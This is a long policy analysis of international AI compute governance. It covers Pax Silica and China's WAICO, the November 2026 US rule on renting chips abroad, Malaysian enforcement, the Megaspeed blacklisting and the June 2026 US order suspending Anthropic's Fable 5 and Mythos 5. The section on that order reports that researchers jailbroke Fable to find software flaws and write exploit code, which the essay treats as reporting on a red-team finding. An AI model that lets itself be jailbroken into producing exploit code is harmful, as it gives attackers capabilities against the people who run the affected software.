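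Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India and Sweden soon followed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that ten more signatories joined in one week in June. The European Commission signed for the EU, one of the ten, on June 25. The National listed 21 members that day, including Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the Philippines. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August, the latest figure available. Taiwan took part as a partner without signing.

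The Philippines also expects to sign a separate framework agreement before the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The country has offered a 4,000-acre industrial center for advanced electronics, which would be the group's first such site. Critics say the project would displace farming and fishing communities.

In its paper *Pax Silica*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the December declaration a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The declaration comes closest to export control in a passage on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The later San Francisco Declaration repeats that passage and refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government continues to enforce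 whatever rules it already has. This does not restrict renting compute to foreigners in host countries that have no rule on it.

The Dutch case shows how loosely the declaration binds the countries that join it. The Netherlands stayed out at first, despite repeated American requests, but had joined by late June. Five months later, its government was openly trying to stop the MATCH Act, and nothing in the declaration prevented it from doing so.

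The AI Opportunity Statement moves away from access control. When 35 countries signed it, Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". That same month, the US order on Anthropic's two newest models had barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of every other Pax Silica member. A State Department representative told The National that American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". That position is coherent for the United States, but it gives the other members no say over which restrictions apply to them.

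### Ten signatures in San Francisco

The San Francisco Declaration comes closer to security policy. Tulsa Today prints the full text. The ten signatories are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. They agree on what they mean by two terms:

- *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if hostile actors who acquired them would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The definition also covers technologies whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could threaten the participants' security.
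- *Critical infrastructure* includes the physical and digital systems that underpin those supply chains, such as ports, communications and energy networks.

The first definition could cover model weights, and the second could cover data centers, although the text mentions neither. The text may not cover a Chinese company that lawfully rents chips in a member state, since the company acquires no hardware and the host may have authorized the arrangement. The signatories affirm that protection is "a shared endeavor", but they don't agree to license exports, check customers or refuse anyone service, and they set no deadlines or penalties. According to a footnote, "super intelligence", the term used throughout, means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

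Five proposed working groups would do the practical work, covering innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security group could in principle draw up a common way to check customers. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, described the declaration as a move toward practical cooperation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

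Funding is also uncertain. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that Congress had appropriated any of it or that anyone had spent it. The department also invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify high-value cargo, starting in Panama, with faster processing for trusted shippers. The system might help against smuggling, but it cannot identify a customer who rents chips that arrived legally.

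### Membership and chip supply

The United States could use access to chips to reward membership in Pax Silica, but it has not allocated them on that basis. Saudi Arabia received its chip approvals without signing the December declaration. Talks about its joining were in the "early stages" in January 2026, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), and it was not on the June list. Singapore helped found the group and signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. Yet the US rule issued at almost the same time made Singapore one of five countries that newly need licenses for advanced chips, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

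Members do get some benefits. The UAE's minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said his country would get faster reviews of its investments in the United States and "seats on the table". The State Department also offers members help buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies still appear unable to join the consortiums that sell them. These benefits may justify signing a declaration, but they would hardly compensate a host country for closing a data center to its main tenant.

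The growth in membership fits Barrett's finding that treaties attract many members when they require little. More governments signed the statement against strict regulation than the supply-chain declaration, and the fewest signed the San Francisco statement on security. That last count is weak evidence, though, because the State Department presented the security statement at a retreat for founding members, and other members might have signed if asked.

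### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an organization with a much more conventional legal form, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan among the founders. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states, among others. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister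 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the total to at least 34.

WAICO offers its members wider access to AI and a part in governing it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists objectives that include more international cooperation, better access to AI technologies and services, and safe and trustworthy AI. Xi Jinping presented the organization as a response to calls from the Global South. None of these aims would oblige Indonesia to refuse an American customer or to buy Chinese chips. Unlike Pax Silica's declarations, WAICO's agreement creates an institution, but its stated purposes are about as undemanding.

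The two groups also compete less directly than their membership lists suggest. The United States mainly supplies chips to host countries, while China often wants to rent chips from them. A country like Indonesia needs both the supplier and the customer, and has good reason to sign whatever either side offers as long as signing has no downside. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026). WAICO has so far not asked its members to choose between the two groups.

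### How the methods do on the four tests

The Diffusion Rule had the widest coverage because it applied to every country without requiring any of them to join. The Gulf deals cover only two hosts, but the UAE matters more than its current share of compute suggests because it can build quickly for customers that others refuse. Pax Silica has members on several continents, but The National's June list of members includes neither Malaysia nor Indonesia, which host most of the known large sites with probable Chinese tenants. WAICO includes Indonesia but has no apparent plan to impose restrictions there.

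These arrangements drew their authority almost entirely from American export law. G42 could lose its exemption if it broke the terms, but a government that ignores a Pax Silica declaration faces no penalty under it. The declarations don't require members to pass laws on who may rent computing power, so signing one doesn't give a host country the legal power to refuse a tenant.

Detection is probably best in the Gulf, because the United States deals with a few large operators and has an official in the UAE. It is unclear how much that official can see of a tenant's business. The Diffusion Rule would have required larger buyers in middle-tier countries to get US approval, but nobody learned how well this would have worked.

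The rule failed because a new American president disagreed with it, before any partner had a chance to break it. The Gulf deals depend on the same president, and a successor could restore license requirements as easily as he removed them. But the deals are backed by physical investments, and both sides would lose money by abandoning them.

The best argument for flexible projects over treaties is that once two countries have built a data center together, their officials have to keep talking. An essay on the UAE Embassy site credits the partnership to years of relationship-building, follow-up and repeated meetings among the same few people. A treaty might take years to ratify, and governments can still leave it.

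The critics are right that Pax Silica's texts don't commit any member to refuse a customer, but informality alone doesn't explain this. CoCom wasn't a treaty either, yet its members agreed on common lists of banned goods. Pax Silica's working groups could write a similar list of customers or uses, which members could apply under their own laws. Until they do, shared projects mostly commit members to keep supplying one another. The Abu Dhabi campus gives both governments a reason to keep the machines running, but the reason to turn away a paying tenant still has to come from Washington's control of future shipments.

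## Setting and enforcing rules on who may use the chips

On November 19, 2026, the United States began using its control over chip shipments to restrict the renting of chips abroad. It did so through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from certain countries to train advanced models on American chips. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

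### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips.

An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance because ByteDance is headquartered in China. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US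 AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents a Chinese company 500 Nvidia H100 chips at one site and 400 at another. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the two sites provide 7.9 million and 6.3 million, both under the limit. But if the operator has networked the sites to share work as a single pool, BIS counts them as "linked data centers" and adds the figures. The total of 14.2 million exceeds the limit, so anyone who ships more chips there needs a license.

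The rule also applies to chips that arrived long ago. If an operator bought its chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later rents them to ByteDance, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though nobody has moved a chip. The operator then needs a license, even if it is American or did not import the chips itself. Treating a change of customer as a movement of goods lets BIS regulate a service under a law about exports. This interpretation is the part of the rule most open to a legal challenge. BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act that would have given it clearer authority, but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law.

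An exporter must obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) describes the missing information more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, a cautious server maker will probably stop supplying an operator with poor records.

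Operators must also check whom their customers work for. Holland & Knight explains that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to a Chinese company. An operator in Johor may therefore have to ask a Singaporean start-up who its clients are.

One exception covers computing used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video or product a user sees. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance would clearly benefit, since TikTok depends on such a system. The exception is hard to check because it depends on what the chips are computing, which a customer can change by loading different software.

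Operators that already served these companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that don't get one will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift, so an operator that misses the deadline may mainly risk its future supply of chips.

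BIS also maintains that an older control already required a license if a Chinese company was the real buyer of the chips, or if it remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). This cap suggests that Nvidia was already worried about a 50% line, although it applied to new business rather than to a data center's computing power.

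### Five more countries, and the UAE

A separate part of the rule now requires a license for advanced chips to enter or change hands in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers chips more likely to be passed on to forbidden users there than in other places. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Johor without this license, but would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP there to ByteDance.

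This part gives host governments a reason to enforce the rules. When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS, according to The National Law Review. BIS can also add countries to the list. The Commerce Department said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklistings, The Vanguard USA reported. Several partners have complained about the licenses and threats.

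Holland & Knight lists a license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved recipients. This matches the July exemption in the Federal Register. G42 can therefore still import chips without a license, but under the new end-use control it would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of compute to a Chinese company. An American company not on the approved list gets less favorable treatment in Abu Dhabi than in Johor, because the general exemption for American firms applies only in the five countries.

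### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit is equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, a training run might use 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 760 chips would deliver

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The usual estimate for training GPT-4 is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times as many. A company that stayed at the limit would need more than two years to perform that many.

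The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because each number is half as long. A developer that can train at the lower precision gets almost 5 × 10²⁴ operations out of the same 90 days. Better algorithms matter even more. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Egan cites, a developer in November 2026 could match GPT-4 as released in March 2023 with about a forty-fifth of the compute used to train it. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 760 chips could supply that in about 18 days. This extrapolates an uncertain trend over almost four years, but even if the developer needed five times as much compute, the run would take about three months.

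So the limit won't keep anyone from building a model as good as GPT-4, but it is much better suited to stopping frontier training. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives had rented about 300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. If those were H100s, that is at least three times the limit. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance would be more than a hundred times the limit. Projects like these now need a license, which BIS may still grant.

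Below the limit, a Chinese company can run a model for a modest number of users, adapt an existing open-weight model, or train a small specialized one, which could still be dangerous.

Summaries of the rule differ on whose use counts toward the limit. WilmerHale writes that BIS adds up all covered companies' access at a data center, while The National Law Review refers to access for a single company. If ten unrelated Chinese firms rented 100 H100s each, the data center would be over the limit on the first reading and far below it on the second. The first reading would be harsher on cloud providers with many small Chinese customers, none of which could train anything close to the frontier. It would also be harder to evade by splitting one customer's demand among several companies.

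WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The actual gap is wider than the difference between the two numbers, because the old limit applied to each year's shipments, so a recipient could have accumulated more chips every year, while the new one caps the capacity a data center can provide at any time.

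### What the host country has to do

American officials can stop a shipment of chips, but once the chips are in Johor, the officials depend on what other people tell them. The host government has, or could get by asking, much of the information that would reveal a tenant barred from using the chips.

Customs officers can record who imported which chips and where they were going. If the record includes serial numbers, an inspector could later compare it with the machines in the building. The company register should show who owns a tenant, but the ownership records are often abroad, in Singapore for Speedmatrix and in the Cayman Islands for Aolani. A host acting alone must ask foreign registries for help, while coalition members could agree to open their registries to each other. They could also add up how much compute one customer rents across all their countries, which no single host can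 do.

The host also has to impose the penalties, at least if they are to be quick. Malaysia can suspend a local operator's permit or cut off its power faster than the United States can blacklist or prosecute it. But to do so, Malaysia needs a law that makes the conduct illegal there, and in November 2026 it did not yet have one for chip rental.

The plans Malaysia announced in November mainly address the re-export of chips rather than who uses them within the country. On November 12, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that the law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know each center's operator, large cloud tenants and location. Johari said that 117 projects had approval and 55 were running, The Vanguard USA reported. He also said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers,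 imported chips and later re-exported them, and that he wanted restricted chips to come in only for domestic use. But using a chip in Johor to train a model for ByteDance is arguably domestic use, so it would meet Johari's condition and still violate the American rule.

The policy began to change after that rule took effect. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper, in a reply reprinted by The Jakarta Post, that the ministry would also collect customer information on a continuing basis. However, operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. That is enough to help Washington enforce its rule, but a coalition that wanted to find dangerous training runs on any manufacturer's chips would also need to know about chips outside those controls, including any made in China.

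Operators may be reluctant to hand over customer records, partly because of their confidentiality agreements. BIS also now claims that some past rentals broke the law, so an honest declaration could become evidence against the operator. An analyst at MBSB Research, a Malaysian firm, suggested a secure and confidential reporting system that would identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. The system would work better if Malaysia and the United States first agreed on how to treat what operators disclose about the period before the rule.

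### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how long an investigation can take even when three governments are interested. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* reports that American and Singaporean officers visited a site together that year and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, until November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

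Because of the listing, these companies need a license for anything subject to US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. The listing does not establish that they did anything illegal. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the listing and notes that it cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place. The Justice Department has promised to prosecute any crimes that "may have occurred".

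The other claims are allegations. Johnson mentions reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have reached China. US authorities also suspect her of spying for China. RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) reports that Reuters could not verify the espionage claims and that China rejects them. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. One of the seven listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

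The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips in Malaysia on Alibaba's behalf. Even if the report is accurate, whether this was legal may depend on BIS's disputed reading of the older control. Sending restricted chips to China without a license, by contrast, would clearly violate US law.

Malaysia's position shifted within two weeks. On November 12, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. By November 24, after the blacklisting, he said that agencies were checking the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. His ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brought its own servers and chips into a data center, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. Johari also asked Nvidia to be more open about whom it sells to. The request is reasonable, because Nvidia had stopped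 selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and the host government would have benefited from knowing this then.

### What each method of detection can see

No single check can show both where the chips are and who is using them. The table compares the main methods, assuming the people who carry them out are competent and honest.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by the operator | Who signed the contract, who pays and who owns the customer | Hidden owners; clients of the customer; tenants of a colocation landlord |
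| Chip location verification | Roughly where a chip is, at any time | Who is using it, and for what |
| Import records | How many chips entered the country, and for whom | Chips that came in under a false description; later movements; remote users |
| Power records | Whether a site is busy, and roughly how large it is | The number and type of chips; one customer's share |
| Inspections | Which chips are physically present; customer records, if inspectors may read them | Anything that happens between visits |

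Location verification would work by having a chip answer a coded message from a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between them. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which would prove that a chip registered in Johor has not moved to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require such a mechanism in exported advanced chips. Location verification would be valuable against smuggling, which may have supplied a third of China's compute through 2025, and would spare inspectors many visits. It would not prevent renting, because a rented chip stays at its registered location.

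Power records have the opposite weakness, because they cover a whole site. A group of 760 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, counting servers and cooling, so a forbidden customer could exceed the American limit using about 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt data center. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that chips' power draw varies and that the plan could fail without physical audits. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would visit the sites. Power data could still reveal large discrepancies. If a company has imported 10,000 chips and its hall uses almost no electricity, the chips are either idle or somewhere else. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power they reserve but do not use, which should make their declared needs more realistic.

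Inspections look practical for now, because one team visiting a site each week could see all 55 operating data centers in just over a year. To find out who was using the chips, the team would need the right to read billing and access records, and a member who could understand them. Inspectors would also need to make occasional unannounced visits.

Customer checks are the only method in the table that routinely deals with the user, and the November rule rightly depends on them. But the operator has a financial interest in believing its customers, and people can evade the checks by using intermediaries or concealing who owns a company, as they do in banking. Hosts could make this harder by comparing the operator's records with other sources, such as tax filings, the company register and the server maker's sales records. A new company with no employees that rents thousands of chips deserves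 a closer look, even if its paperwork is in order.

### A much stricter limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted an international agreement that would go much further. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before researchers know how to make it safe, so it would restrict everybody's computing, not just China's. Members would move their AI chips into a smaller number of declared data centers, where monitors could check that people used them only for permitted work. Each unmonitored site could have at most the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American limit is 47 times higher and applies only to certain customers.

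Some readers think a limit of 16 H100s is too low. One critic used an estimate that the largest training runs take 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years for that, far longer than the ban is likely to last. He proposed a limit of about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. Another commenter added that 16 H100s would not have enough memory to train a frontier model.

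MIRI's drafters replied that they were trying to prevent much smaller training runs. Their agreement would forbid any training above 10²⁴ operations, 1/500 of the critic's figure. At the same utilization, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about four years and 64 in about one. With 8-bit numbers, which the drafters consider the better assumption, 16 chips would take about two years and 64 about six months. A group with 64 chips could therefore break the agreement's central rule within months at a site that nobody was required to monitor. Customers below the American limit could break it in about a month.

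So the disagreement is mostly about which models are dangerous. Anyone who worries only about models beyond today's frontier can accept 64 chips, provided that algorithms improve slowly. The critic allows for a tenfold gain over 50 years, which seems too small, since the trend Egan cites would produce that gain in a little over two years. A ban might slow the trend by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but the trend would have to slow enormously for the critic's allowance to be enough.

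The better argument against a threshold of 16 is that it would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, which a university department or a medium-sized company might own. Two servers draw too little power to stand out on an electricity bill. Malaysia is struggling to find out who uses 55 large data centers. Under MIRI's draft, it would also have to make sure that no office, laboratory or warehouse in the country had more than two such servers. Supplier states could make this easier by tracking every chip from the factory, but that would do little about chips people have already bought.

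## Setting rules on who may use the models

A host government can find the building that holds a chip, but it has fewer ways to control a model offered online. If Malaysia banned a model from Johor's data centers, the developer could still serve a user in Kuala Lumpur from Virginia, and the user might notice only a slightly slower reply. The developer also decides who gets an account, and its customer records may never enter the user's country. The developer's home state therefore usually has the most direct power over access. In June 2026, the United States made the first known use of export law to control a particular frontier model.

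### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real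 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that their sales platforms and coding tools might be automatically sending requests to the models from foreign employees, even those who had never opened an Anthropic account.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. The list included more than 100 organizations, according to the Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic.

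The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence, and foreign users got it back on the same terms as Americans. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique behind the dispute more than 99% of the time, but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the US government, among other things, early access to major new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research.

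Foreign users waited longer for Mythos 5. Although the legal control had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its international partners. In early July, NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the status of foreign users such as the European Commission as undefined. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on September 10 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had proposed this in late May. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed source, neither did the British government's AI testing institute, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

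### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. A person familiar with the matter gave Semafor a second reason, which was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group or how.

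Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if those results are right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in the Amazon report. The company did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they follow a transparent process set out in statute.

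Barring foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American hacker could use it too. The ban fits the suspicion about China better, but that suspicion doesn't explain why Canadians and Britons also lost access. The choice of legal tool probably explains their exclusion. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* notes that the executive order expressly created no mandatory licensing. Officials who wanted to compel a developer to act quickly could turn to export law, which restricts what foreigners can access.

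The White House has also limited access to a model without compelling the developer. It asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### How allies reacted

According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, French President Emmanuel Macron raised the issue at the G7 summit in June, over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called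 it "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States would not use this leverage.

The US government does not seem to have consulted its allies, and even its own agencies had little part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

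Host countries had no say in the order either. It worked because American courts have jurisdiction over Anthropic's management, staff and main offices, and it would have worked wherever the servers were. A host country with Fable running in a local data center had no practical way to keep the service going. According to published accounts, talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department led to the reversal, and there is no sign that complaints from allies shortened the suspension.

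But the case shows only what one home government can do to a developer that obeys it. It does not show whether a group of foreign governments could make Anthropic refuse a customer or withdraw a model that the United States wanted it to sell.

### Is using a model online an export?

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the order's legal basis. The department relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. That regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown calls its use against all foreigners unprecedented.

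The harder question is whether anything was exported. Model weights plainly cross the border when a developer sends them to a server in Canada, but they stay where they are when a Canadian types a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review published an essay on whether the second case counts as an export.

The government's position depends on the idea of a deemed export. Under US law, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in California. Reddie explains that, by this logic, letting a foreign national use a powerful model is like teaching them controlled knowledge.

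But BIS itself had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website when the order came out. The pending Remote Access Security Act would also have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

A defender of the order could reply that the old opinions concerned ordinary business software, whereas a model that writes working attack code gives the user something close to technical know-how. This is a fair point about some answers, but most people don't use Fable to write attack code, so the argument supports a control on dangerous outputs much better than a ban on accounts. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls so soon that the court may never rule.

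### The repealed control on model weights

Weights are easier to fit into export law, and the United States briefly had a rule for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into tiers, also created a category for weights, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. Exporters use an item's ECCN to determine which restrictions apply to it.

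According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, export classification 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS believed no existing model had reached that threshold but expected some to do so soon. Exporters would have needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would normally have refused one for destinations outside a short list of allies. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on American chips.

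The control did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest open-weight model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer. The drafters evidently saw little point in restricting a closed model when anyone could download one trained with more operations.

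BIS never enforced the control and removed it in its rule of November 19, 2026, Morrison Foerster reports. That rule's limits on rented compute still affect some models indirectly, but it does not generally require a license to copy a closed model's weights to a server in a country such as Brazil. BIS could, however, send the developer a letter, as it did in June. A host therefore cannot look up in advance which models the United States will let it store.

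### Conditions for models on a host's soil

A host has the clearest authority over copies of a model that are physically in the country. It can forbid data centers to run a model, but the developer will usually be able to serve the same users from elsewhere. A ban by many hosts would hurt the developer more, because serving a popular model takes a lot of compute. But the developer could still serve users from the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. To keep a model out, a government would also have to block the online service, as China does with many foreign websites, and determined users get around such blocks.

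Conditions on stored weights look more promising. A host could require operators to report which frontier models they hold, protect the weights against theft and record every copy. Most developers want this protection anyway, so they would have little reason to leave. Common standards across the coalition would also help, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. With 4E091 gone, the host's law may be the only written rule specifically for the copies on its territory.

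Developers would resist conditions that weakened their control. If a host demanded a spare copy of the weights, so that local users could keep using a model after an order like the US one in June, the developer would probably keep its best models out of that country. A promise of six months' notice before withdrawal would be easier to get but less useful, because an order could force the developer to break it. Anthropic had to obey the June order the same day.

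Buyers can protect themselves more cheaply. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their systems send requests to a frontier model, including through other vendors, and to prepare a substitute. A hospital that has tested a second model can switch to it if access to the first is suspended. A buyer that wants protection against orders from the first model's home state should choose a substitute from a different state, but there are few strong models from outside the United States and China.

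### What the European Commission can do

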